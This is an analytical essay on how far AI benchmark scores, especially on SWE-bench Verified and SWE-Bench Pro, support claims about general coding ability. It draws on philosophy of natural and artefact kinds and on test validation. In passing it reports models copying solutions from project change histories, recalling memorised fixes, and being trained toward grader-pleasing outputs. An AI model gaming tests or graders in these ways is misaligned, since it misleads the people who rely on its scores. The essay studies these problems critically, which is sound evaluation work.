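# Inferring general AI performance from observed behaviour when designers choose some of what is measured

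## From test results to general performance: the inference and what designers control

Evaluating an AI system means running it on a limited number of tasks and inferring how it would do on others. Most public evidence about language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, has this form. A company or an outside group publishes a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Buyers, regulators and researchers then take the score as a guide to how the system will do elsewhere. School examinations work in much the same way, but the people who build an AI system decide much of what goes into its score and often know the test beforehand.

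SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming for about a year and a half. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a bug report or feature request and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two sets of hidden tests then grade the change. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is resolved, while the second checks that nothing else has broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who sees a 70% score on this benchmark in a vendor's slides, decides that the model can handle incoming bugs, and reorganises a team around it.

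Written out, the director's reasoning looks like this:

1. The model resolved 70% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.
2. A model that resolves 70% of those problems will also do well on most other programming work.
3. So this model programs well in general.

Line 1 is the data. Line 2 goes beyond the data, and the score alone does not support it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general form as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M on a set of models F yield a substantial inference I only when combined with assumptions A. Even the modest conclusion that the model would score about 70% on new problems of the same kind needs some assumptions, including that the test problems played no part in building the model, and the director's conclusion needs many more.

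Line 2 is a problem because several descriptions of the model fit the same 500 results. The model may be good at programming, at small repairs to well-known Python projects, or at recalling repairs that those projects have already published. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) makes this point about tests of legal reasoning. The rival descriptions agree on every scored item and differ only on new kinds of work, so adding items from the same narrow source may not distinguish any of them. Even if artefacts support induction as well as gold or oak does, the evaluator must still find out which description to project.

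### How developers make and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the weights, usually in stages.

In pretraining, the network predicts each token in an enormous body of text, including public code, from the tokens before it. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its error is −log p, so a confident wrong guess produces a much larger error than a hesitant one. After each batch of text, the training software shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples chosen by the developers, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores the model's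 attempts at a task, and the training software shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Training tasks for coding can closely resemble test items. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 practice tasks. Like a coding test item, each task has a problem statement, a code repository, and tests that accept or reject the model's fix.

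A test needs items and a scoring rule, and tasks like these also need software around the model. This software, called the harness or scaffold, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output to the model, and stops the run when it reaches a limit.

A grader can accept a wrong solution or reject a right one, errors that Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) call false positives and false negatives in *Introducing FrontierCode*. SWE-bench Verified had both kinds of error. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem statement never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. *SWE-ABS* (2026) addresses false positives with stricter checks for 251 of the 500 problems, reporting that the original checks had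 inflated success rates.

The successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, was little better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken, yet the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the best model must have passed some broken ones. Lenient tests that accept incomplete fixes would explain some of those passes, and lucky or remembered guesses at unstated requirements might explain the rest.

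### Where designers can move a score

Any decision by a system's makers that affects its behaviour or its score is a design choice. There are a lot of places to make one:

- The pretraining data. Public code brings public bug fixes with it, and contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data, can follow without anyone intending it. OpenAI probed models from three companies, its own included, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem statement for at least some tasks.
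- The fine-tuning examples and the reinforcement learning tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement mentions "targeted training for professional environments". *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) sets out a procedure in which groups of failed test items determine how developers change the training data.
- The harness. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page lists models running in different harnesses, some of them the developers' own products. Outside evaluators make such choices too: on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, newer models now get 500 steps where earlier ones got 250. A careless setup can even leave the answer within reach. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models copied SWE-Bench Pro solutions out of the projects' own change histories.
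- The settings and the counting. When OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, the two scores covered different numbers of tasks, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports: 122 for Astra and 113 for Fable. The models also ran at differently named effort settings.
- The version that goes to the test, and the results that go into the announcement. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's launch charts as somewhat selected to flatter.
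- Sometimes the test itself. OpenAI, whose models were among those competing, organised the review that cut 1,699 candidate problems down to the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Companies also report scores on private benchmarks, which, as Ganhotra complains, nobody outside can check.

Few of these choices are dishonest, and some are unavoidable, since every model needs some training data and some step limit. Among them, targeted effort matters most for the inference. This is work by designers that raises the score on a particular test or kind of test.

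Designers choose only part of what a test measures. They choose the data and the objective, but training determines the weights, and very different internal solutions can receive the same reward. A network might learn a general method for tracing a bug to its cause, memorize many fixes, or do some mixture of the two that its designers would struggle to describe.

General performance can turn out better or worse than expected. Anthropic reports, in a passage that appears in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it never explicitly trained for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch of GPT-6.2 that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with. Mowshowitz found Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not match what the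 user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but it is roughly what one would expect if training rewarded outputs that such a grader rated highly.

### Performance, capability and general performance

Performance is what a system did on an occasion, while capability is what it can reliably do when set to do it. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) takes its definition of capability from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Success must also be non-coincidental, which excludes passes that come from memorising or gaming the test.

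*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of solving it reaches a set minimum, so that lucky guesses don't count. A model with a 2% chance per attempt will succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts about 87% of the time, so one recorded success is little evidence that a model can solve a task reliably unless the evaluator also knows how many attempts it made.

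A model can pass a test without having the capability being tested, or fail despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates this with a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. Like the second student, a model fresh from pretraining may be unable to answer in the format a test demands and yet give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this happening on a test about other people's false beliefs. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) found that fine-tuning older models on instructions improved their performance on language tasks but left their underlying competence much the same. A design choice can therefore raise a score legitimately, by removing an obstacle that kept the model from showing what it could already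 do.

*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, shows how this affects the director's inference. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of those, so METR scaled the AI results to that baseline. After that adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests would not have been merged.

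That is bad news for the director, at least for models up to late 2025. But METR declines to call it a limit on capability, because each model got one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would revise after a reviewer's comments. The result is strong evidence against the claim that a model's first drafts are ready to merge, but only weak evidence against the claim that the model can write code maintainers would accept.

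"Programs well in general" needs a similar tightening. General performance is how well a system does across a stated range of tasks and conditions, most of them untested. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give it a formula:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the performance of model M on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution that sets how much each task counts. The formula gives the model's average performance over tasks drawn from Q.

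General performance depends on Q. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of small repairs and 30% of large new designs. The same model's general performance is 78% if repairs make up four fifths of the work, and 42% if they make up one fifth. Dhar and colleagues add that the average alone hides too much, since one system may fail only on the hardest tasks and another, with the same average, only on trivial ones.

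People sometimes state the range of tasks they mean. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick's range is "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer", and he sets aside most actual jobs. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* discusses the Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis, done to a standard that a paying client would accept. A score can be good evidence of performance on one of these ranges of tasks and poor evidence of performance on the other.

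### When a design choice weakens, strengthens or reverses the inference

Call a system *generally good* if its general performance over the stated range is above some stated bar, and say that it *passes* if its test score is above some cutoff. How much a pass should move an evaluator depends on the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(pass, if generally good) ÷ P(pass, if not generally good)

Bayes' rule implies that, after a pass, the odds that the system is generally good equal the prior odds multiplied by LR. An LR of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A design choice weakens the inference if it lowers LR towards 1 and strengthens it if it raises LR further above 1. If it lowers LR below 1, it reverses the inference, making a pass evidence that the system is not generally good.

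The numbers below are invented, and they start from even odds, where the confidence after a pass is simply LR ÷ (1 + LR).

| Situation | Chance of a pass if generally good | Chance of a pass if not | Ratio | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special effort on the test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| Designers tuned the system to the test | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Evaluators have ruled out memorising | 0.9 | 0.02 | 45 | about 98% |
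| Narrow systems pass more easily than good ones | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 40% |

The good system's chance of passing is 0.9 in each of the first three rows. Tuning weakens the evidence only by making mediocre systems more likely to pass, and ruling out memorising helps by removing one way they could. A developer therefore adds little by pointing out that a strong system would have passed anyway. The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. An evaluator who starts at 20% confidence ends at about 69% with a ratio of 9, but only about 27% with a ratio of 1.5.

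A ratio can also be close to 1 without any targeted effort, because the test is easy. On SvelteBench, a narrow coding test, 31 models score 100%, including Gemma 4 31B, a small open model, while Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger system, scores 93.3%. Doing well on SvelteBench is therefore almost no evidence that a model programs well in general.

Reversal is harder to find in practice. A near example comes from OpenAI, which reported that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which release had introduced it. A capable programmer with no memory of the project would probably fail that task, while a weak one who remembered the release notes might pass. For the ratio to fall below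 1, though, such memories would have to be more common among systems that are *not* generally good than among those that are. OpenAI found signs of them in every leading model it probed, so the ratio on these tasks was probably close to 1 rather than below it.

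## Do artefacts support induction as natural kinds do?

The engineering director expected a model that resolves 70% of a fixed set of problems to be good in other ways too. Similarly, a chemist who finds that a few samples of pure copper conduct electricity expects the next sample to conduct it. The usual explanation for why the chemist's inference works is that copper is a natural kind, a grouping whose members share properties for a reason that does not depend on how we classify them. A language model is an artefact, something that people made on purpose, and its makers could have combined its properties differently. Artefacts still seem to support some induction of this sort, although some philosophers have concluded that they support none. Working out why they do helps to show when a benchmark score can mislead.

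### Projectible properties

A property is projectible if its presence in observed cases is good evidence of its presence in unobserved ones. Nelson Goodman showed that observations alone can't settle which properties are projectible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives a version of his example, in which a thing is "grue" if it is observed before 2050 and is green, or is observed after 2050 and is blue. Every emerald on record is both green and grue, so the record fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two claims imply different colours for emeralds first seen after 2050, but digging up more emeralds now would support both equally.

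The director faced the same problem, since several descriptions of the model fitted its results. A model is "benchgood" if it programs well on the 12 projects behind SWE-bench Verified and badly everywhere else. The evaluator is worse off than the gem collector in one way. Nobody knows of a process that would make emeralds grue, but a developer could make a fairly benchgood model by training it almost entirely on those projects.

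Goodman's own answer was that "green" has a long history of use in successful predictions and "grue" has none. Willard Van Orman Quine held that projectible terms pick out kinds, which are sets of similar things. He thought people can recognise the relevant similarities because natural selection shaped their sense of similarity. Neither answer helps an evaluator of language models much, because predictions about these models have a short history and our sense of which tasks go together comes from long experience of people.

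According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Richard Boyd and Hilary Kornblith held that members of a natural kind share a loose cluster of properties because some causal mechanism produces the cluster. Boyd had biological species in mind. Tigers, for example, resemble one another because of common descent, interbreeding and similar environments, though a particular tiger may lack some typical trait.

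Copper is a simpler case. Each atom has 29 protons and a single outer electron, and in a piece of the metal these outer electrons move through the lattice and carry current. So a chemist has a reason to expect the next sample to conduct, beyond the fact that past samples did. We have no such reason to generalise from some round green things to others. The group includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which need not have anything else in common.

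A benchmark score, such as "resolves 70% of these problems", may define a grouping more like "copper" or more like "round and green". The Open Encyclopedia makes a related point about psychological tests. If intelligence is simply whatever an IQ test measures, the test can't fail to measure it, but calling someone intelligent then adds nothing to reporting their score. A grouping is useful only if its members share further properties that the test did not measure.

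### The argument against artefacts

The case against artefacts goes roughly as follows:

1. Tested properties are good evidence about untested ones only if some shared cause makes them occur together.
2. People group artefacts by form or function, so that anything which keeps time counts as a clock.
3. Makers choose the form and the function, and many different inner structures can deliver them.
4. So members of an artefact kind need not share any cause that ties their properties together, and their tested properties say little about the rest.

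*Antirealism and Artefact Kinds* (Soavi, 2009) quotes a well-known statement of the argument by the philosopher Stephen Schwartz. Finding that several chairs have upholstery gives no support to the claim that all chairs do. Schwartz thought that if a scientist closely examined a good specimen of a chair to discover the nature of chairs, we would conclude that the scientist was crazy. Clocks and knives seem to support induction no better. One clock runs on a falling weight and another on a battery, and a knife can be made of stone, glass or steel.

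Suppose the buyer of a used car notices that it is red and has a diesel engine. The manufacturer chose both features equally deliberately, but the buyer can infer much more from the engine type. From it, the buyer can work out what fuel the car takes, which spare parts will fit it and what sort of mechanic can repair it, and other cars with that engine will be alike in these ways. The buyer can infer almost nothing else about the car from its colour, and the next car of the same model may well be blue.

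The premise that makers choose an artefact's properties is therefore true but not enough to support the argument. Colour fails to project because a manufacturer can change it without changing anything else, whereas replacing a diesel engine with an electric motor requires other changes too. A chosen property projects to the extent that other properties depend on it. If developers could raise a benchmark score without changing much of what the model does elsewhere, the score would fail to project for the same reason colour does.

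A thing can be man-made and still support induction. Synthetic elements, for example, can belong to natural kinds, as the Internet Encyclopedia notes. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, compared two imitation sapphires, one made of glass with the right colour and the other a manufactured gem that chemists cannot distinguish from the natural stone. A jeweller who knows that a gem is of the manufactured sort can predict its hardness, density and behaviour under heat from what is known about sapphire. The glass resembles sapphire only in colour, so the jeweller cannot predict its other properties this way.

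### Finer groupings and missing causes

Soavi thinks that the chair example groups things at the wrong level. Tigers have stripes, but nobody concludes that mammals do, and "mammal" is still a respectable kind. "Chair" is a similarly broad category. If one chair of a particular design holds a person's weight, we can reasonably expect other chairs of that design to hold it too. Schwartz's defenders could reply that this inference depends on the wood, as it does when we infer from one burning wooden chair that another would burn. But a chair's strength also depends on its structure, which is part of its design.

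"Language model" is a category about as broad as "clock". A particular released version is much narrower, and every copy of it runs on the same weights, so two copies are more alike than any two oaks. Inferring from one copy to another is therefore very safe if the settings and surrounding software match. But the director needed to infer from some tasks to others within a single system, and knowing that all the copies are identical doesn't help with that.

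The premise that projection needs a shared cause is also open to doubt. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, defends the view that a kind is natural to the degree that it is projectible, whatever the cause. On this view, "discovered on a Tuesday" scores very low, "tiger" scores high, and jade falls somewhere in between, because it is two different minerals that are both hard and suitable for stone tools. Valero also describes an example by Matthew Slater in which Peg, Ralph and Quinn are friends who like to go out together. Anyone who spots Peg at the mall can expect to find the other two, even without knowing why they are friends.

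This is right up to a point, and evaluators do rely on patterns that nobody can explain. But suppose somebody starts paying Peg to appear at the mall. Peg will now turn up without the others, and a person who knows only the old pattern could not predict this. An unexplained correlation between a test score and other abilities could break in the same way, because companies gain from high scores. Knowing the cause would tell an evaluator which changes could break the pattern. So a shared cause may not be necessary for projection, but it matters more when somebody has a motive to separate the properties.

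The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* summarises the philosopher Crawford Elder's theory, which argues that many artefacts do have a shared cause in copying. Cats have whiskers of much the same shape because whiskers help them find their way in the dark, and reproduction copies what works. Floor lamps likewise have much in common because they help people find their way in the dark and manufacturers copy successful designs. Elder called both "copied kinds". Members of a copied kind share a characteristic shape, a function that explains why the shape gets copied, and a usual setting alongside other things. Elder conceded that neckties don't qualify, since they do not seem to have a proper function.

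AI developers also copy network designs, data and training methods that have worked before, which gives different models some common causes. But copying preserves what developers select for. If they keep the methods that produced high benchmark scores, the surviving methods will reliably produce high scores. Other good properties will survive only if the same methods produce them or if somebody checked for them too.

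### Hidden natures and makers' knowledge

Schwartz's second reason for thinking that chairs are a poor subject for science was that there is nothing to find out about them. He held that a word like "chair" just abbreviates a description of form and function. Hilary Putnam and Kornblith disagreed. Putnam's best-known example is a planet where a liquid looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ instead of H2O. Putnam concluded that this liquid is not water, because "water" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as our samples, even if speakers know nothing about that nature. He and Kornblith applied the same theory to words for artefacts. Kornblith suggested that a Martian could refer to our doorstops without any idea of what they are for.

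An example of Soavi's makes Schwartz's position harder to hold. Archaeologists dig up some small, flat metal objects with a blade on one side, decide they are medical instruments, and name them "glabres". Years later they find documents showing that people used glabres in sacrifices. The archaeologists would say they had been wrong about glabres, not that glabres don't exist. Soavi concludes that the difference between gold and chairs lies in what we happened to know at the start. Makers don't know everything about their products either. Engineers test artefacts because knowing the materials and structure often isn't enough to predict how they will behave, and the tests reveal properties nobody predicted.

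Amie Thomasson took a position between these two. In *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003), she argued that something belongs to an artefact kind only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make a thing of that kind. The maker must also have a substantive idea of what such a thing is, and this idea must largely match that of some earlier group of makers, if there were any. Makers therefore can't be massively wrong about what makes something a member of the kind, because then they would not have made things of that kind at all.

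James Nelson offered a counterexample in which aliens secretly make all our pencils as devices for monitoring us. Thomasson replies that in this story the aliens are the makers, the objects are monitoring devices, and no pencils exist.

Makers' knowledge, on this account, has limits that matter a good deal for AI:

- It belongs to makers. Everyone else has to investigate, much as they would with a mineral.
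- It is firmest for kinds with strict specifications, such as a double-breasted waistcoat, and weaker for loose ones such as bottles and dresses, where the makers' idea has drifted over the years.
- It covers only the features that makers intend a thing of that kind to have. An artefact's weight, flammability and chemical properties may depend on its physical make-up, whatever anyone believes about them.
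- It doesn't include certainty about having made a given thing.

A developer who sets out to make a model that programs well knows, at least roughly, what would count as success. But the developer has to test the resulting network, like anybody else, to find out whether it programs well. Developers can gather more evidence because they can inspect the weights and training data, which outsiders often cannot, but this does not make their word about untested behaviour authoritative.

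### Judging a kind by its inferences

So far the dispute has been about whether artefact kinds are real in the way that copper is. Thomas Reydon suggested starting instead with how useful kinds are for inference and explanation. Philosophers long treated a kind as natural only if it existed independently of human minds and had an essence, a set of properties that all of its members and nothing else possess. Biological species don't fit that description, since they change over time and have no sharp boundaries, yet biologists make successful predictions about them. Reydon described a turn towards judging kinds by their usefulness, provided that they are useful because they correspond in some way to how the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nothing in this approach rules out, in principle, a single account of natural kinds and artefact kinds.

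*Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) makes the related complaint that theories of kinds have paid too little attention to how scientists actually classify things. Guengoer (2023), in *Artifact Concept Pluralism*, argues that there are several correct ways of sorting things into artefact kinds. This fits language models well, because one can group them by size, developer, training method or score, and each grouping supports different predictions. Models of the same size need similar hardware, for instance, but may differ a lot in how well they write code.

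Reydon's approach seems the most useful for an evaluator because it replaces a general question about artefacts with many smaller ones that evidence can settle. The tradeoff is that each inference needs its own support. A sceptic can't dismiss every benchmark on the ground that artefacts aren't natural kinds, and a developer can't defend one by showing that language models are a natural kind.

Something similar applies to capabilities, which are dispositions, like the fragility of a vase. In *Is There a Metaphysically Robust Distinction Between Natural and Artificial Dispositions?*, Giannotti concludes that if natural dispositions, such as those of an electron, are real properties, then so are the artificial ones that engineers put into a device. Giannotti examines eight features that might separate the two kinds and finds that none of them does.

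Giannotti gives the example of an electronic lock that opens a door when it reads your card. An exact duplicate of the lock, connected to a list that leaves you out, would not open for you. Giannotti suggests that the disposition may therefore belong to the whole system, including the list and the door, rather than to the lock alone. Similarly, an agent's model may fix bugs in one harness but fail in another, in which case the capability belongs to the model and harness together. A score from one combination is then weaker evidence about a different one.

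Real dispositions can still be poor evidence about each other. For example, a lock's disposition to open for your key card is real, but it is no evidence of whether the lock would survive a fire.

### Simon on tasks and inner structure

Whether a tested disposition is evidence about an untested one depends partly on the system's internal workings, and in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) explains why behaviour often fails to reveal them. Simon treats an artefact as a meeting point between an inner environment (its substance and organisation) and an outer environment (its surroundings). A well-adapted artefact does what its goal requires in those surroundings, so people can often predict its behaviour from the goal and the surroundings while knowing very little about the inside. For example, economists predict how a profit-maximising firm will change its prices after a new sales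 tax without studying how the firm makes decisions.

The drawback is that many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A device that counts to one thousand might be a notched wheel with a ratchet or a row of ten electrical switches, which together have 1,024 possible settings. If the device works properly, an observer can't tell which mechanism is inside, however many times it counts to one thousand, because the task determines the behaviour they see.

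Adaptation has limits, however, and at those limits an artefact's inner structure starts to show in its behaviour. If someone tries to make an electric motor reverse direction faster than it can, its response depends on its own electrical and mechanical properties as well as on the command. A bridge in ordinary use is just a level surface for vehicles, and we learn about its materials when somebody overloads it.

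Simon applied this to living things too. In the chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*, an ant crosses a beach on a path so irregular that it is hard to describe. Most of the path's complexity comes from the pebbles and dunes, so the ant itself may be simple. Simon proposed that human thinking is similar, and that only a few inner limits show in it. This proposal relies on counting a person's stored memories as part of the environment to which thinking adapts, rather than as part of the thinker.

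On this argument, the score may be a good guide if the director's bugs closely resemble the tasks to which training adapted the model, and the director doesn't need a theory of neural networks to use it. Outside that range, it can be of little use. A network with a general method for tracing bugs and one with a vast store of old fixes might both resolve 90% of the problems from well-known projects. On a private code base that a company wrote last month, the second network might do far worse, and five problems from that code base might be enough to tell the two apart.

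Trained networks complicate Simon's method of prediction, which is to ask what a rationally designed system would do in the circumstances. The method works only if the observer knows what the system is adapted to. Training adapts a network to whatever earned reward, which may differ from what the designers wanted. An evaluator who asks what a good programmer would do may therefore predict its behaviour less accurately than one who asks what would have passed the training tests.

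The other is memory. Simon could set a person's memories aside, at least in theory, but a network's memories and methods are stored in the same weights. Its inner structure can therefore show in its successes too. For example, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter name `edit_only`, which no amount of skill at the stated task could have supplied.

Engineers can roughly calculate a bridge's limit before anyone reaches it. Nobody can yet do this for a large neural network, so evaluators have to look for its limits by trial, using tasks that are longer, stranger or newer than those in training.

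### Grown or built

The argument against artefacts depends on makers choosing the properties of what they make, which is only partly true of trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." No one planned how a network should do a given task, and the researchers who trained it typically don't know how it works.

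Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain why a network generalises as it does by studying the parts and operations inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the field to a natural science with an unusual subject. A physicist who studies the weather has only imperfect measurements, whereas a researcher with access to a network can read every weight exactly, compute the output for any input, and change any part to see what happens. The researcher still can't explain the network's generalisation, despite knowing everything about its smallest pieces.

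"Grown" is a largely accurate description, but developers still make all the design choices that surround training, and they discard versions that disappoint them. Farming is perhaps a better comparison. Simon regarded corn and cattle as artefacts of human ingenuity, and a ploughed field as no more natural than an asphalt street. Systems that engineers build part by part can also surprise them. Simon's example is early time-sharing computers, which let many people use one machine at once. The designers had only fragments of theory to guide them on how such a system would behave, so they had to study it by experiment. Growing and building seem to differ in degree, although large networks are much closer to grown than built.

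Growth also doesn't make a network's properties projectible. It removes one reason for doubt, that the makers picked each property separately, but the properties still need a shared cause. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that this cause comes from regularities in the world. The training data reflect these regularities, and a network generalises to the extent that it learns them. If a network has learned the regularity behind a whole family of tasks, that learning would be a shared cause of its success on tested and untested tasks, as the electron cloud is a shared cause of copper's properties.

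Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb instead, and they cite work in which models trained on randomised data memorise it without generalising. So the sort of cause that Boyd and Kornblith wanted exists in some networks for some behaviours. Finding similar circuits in separately trained networks would be one sign of such a cause, but a test score alone doesn't show whether one exists.

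### Specified, trained-for and by-product properties

Since designers control some properties of a network much more tightly than others, it helps to sort them by how they got there.

Designers set *specified* properties directly, such as the number of layers in the network, the longest text it can take in at once and the number of steps that the harness allows. *Trained-for* properties are those that training rewarded, such as predicting the next token, following instructions or producing code that passes tests. *By-products* are properties that nobody set and that training did not reward as such. The standard definition of an artefact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, excludes unintended by-products such as the shavings from a woodcarving. A network's by-products don't separate from it as shavings do from a carving, because they are in the same weights as its other properties.

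A specified property projects very well across tasks and copies of the same model. If a model can take in at most a million tokens, that limit holds on every task and in every copy. The makers' knowledge of it is authoritative, apart from mistakes in the software, so no test is needed. But the designers may pick another limit for the next version. Nor does the limit show that the model makes good use of a million tokens, which is a different property that has to be tested. Whether a specified property is evidence about others depends on how many of them depend on it, which is why a car's engine is better evidence about its other properties than its colour is.

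Trained-for properties project across the range of tasks that training covered, for the reason Simon gave. Training pushed the network towards success on tasks like those, so success on some of them is good evidence of success on others, whatever the network's inner structure. Outside that range, a network that succeeded in training by a general method will continue to do well for some distance, while one that succeeded by recall will fail almost at once. Which method a network learns depends partly on the variety of the training tasks, since a few hundred similar problems are easier to memorise than millions of different ones. Experiments are needed to find out how far particular trained traits extend.

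By-products are the most varied, and they include both the best and the worst evidence about general performance. Fable 5.2's unplanned gains in robot control are a by-product or close to one. Work on those particular tasks can't explain the gains. A more general improvement probably caused them, and a general improvement would also show up elsewhere. If the developers had prepared for a test, however, that preparation alone might explain a gain of the same size.

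GPT-5.2's memory of when a software project introduced one parameter is also a by-product, but it tells us almost nothing about how the model would do on other work. Better robot control on unfamiliar tasks probably depends on abilities the model uses elsewhere, such as tracking objects and planning a series of moves. The memory depends on a single stored fact, which the model could lose without getting worse at anything else. Paint and engines differ in the same way. So knowing that nobody aimed for a good result rules out one explanation of it, but doesn't show that the result comes from a general ability.

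This gives evaluators some reason to prefer tests that developers have not prepared for, especially when those tests cover many unrelated tasks. A model could do well on one such task because it happened to memorise relevant material, but it is much less likely to do well on forty that way, unless all forty come from the same well-known source.

Reports of by-products need care, though. Companies choose which surprises to announce, and a company that tried fifty unplanned tasks might mention only the three that went well. Outsiders also can't easily check whether an ability was "not explicitly trained for". Pretraining data are so large that they may contain plenty of material on a task no developer thought about, in which case the ability is unplanned but not really new.

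The sorting can also change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a path that people unintentionally wear into the ground by walking from the kitchen to the vegetable garden. If someone likes the path and starts to sweep it clear of leaves, it becomes hard to say whether it is an artefact. Similarly, an AI system's ability can start as a by-product and become something developers train for. Developers notice that a model is unexpectedly good at something, customers ask for more of it, and the next version is trained on it directly. The score on that ability may then rise a lot. That rise would once have suggested a broadly better model, but it might now come from the new training alone.

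## What must be true for a test score to support a wider claim

An evaluator has to identify and check each assumption behind the wider claim to tell a broadly better model from one whose developers aimed at a single ability. People who design psychological and educational tests call this validation, and Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt it to benchmarks. The evaluator states the intended claim exactly, lists conditions under which it would follow from the score, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the claim to what the evidence supports.

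The engineering director's claim that the model programs well in general needs three inferences. Generalisation goes from the 500 problems to new problems of the same sort, extrapolation goes from this test to other programming tests, and conceptualisation goes from tests to programming itself. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, compared such steps to the spans of a bridge, because if one span fails, nobody can cross. Reorganising a team around the model takes a further inference, from a belief about the model to a decision, and this inference depends on costs and side effects that the score does not measure.

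### New items of the same sort

Suppose a model f answers n test items. Item i has a problem xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, and a scoring rule ℓ gives the size of the error in the model's answer. The empirical error is the model's average error on the test:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

On a coding test, ℓ can be 0 when a fix passes and 1 when it fails, so a model that resolves 350 of 500 problems has an empirical error of 0.3. The evaluator wants the expected error, which is the average over everything the same source could have produced:

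R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is a random problem from that source and Y is its correct answer. The formula resembles the one for general performance, except that the weights come from wherever the test-makers found their items rather than from the range of tasks the user cares about.

Three conditions together justify using the first number as an estimate of the second:

- The test items are independent of the model. Training on the items (contamination) breaks this condition most directly, but choosing between versions by their scores breaks it too. If a developer has twenty versions that would each resolve 70% of new problems, the best of them will score about 74% on a 500-item test by luck, assuming that their errors are unrelated. A whole field can break the condition slowly by copying whichever methods scored well.
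- The items are independent draws from one population. This is mostly up to the people who build the test, because they decide what to collect and what to throw out. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, so many of them share code and conventions, and the 500 probably carry less information than 500 unrelated problems would.
- There are enough items. With 500 independent items and a true rate of 70%, chance alone can easily move the score by 4 percentage points in either direction. With 50 items it can move the score by about 13. A developer who reports results on only part of a test makes this worse.

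Weaker conditions are sometimes enough. For example, reusing a test set doesn't always ruin the estimate, but it can widen the margin of error a lot, in which case the evaluator needs more items to reach the same confidence.

Some errors don't shrink however many items there are. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, write the observed result on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

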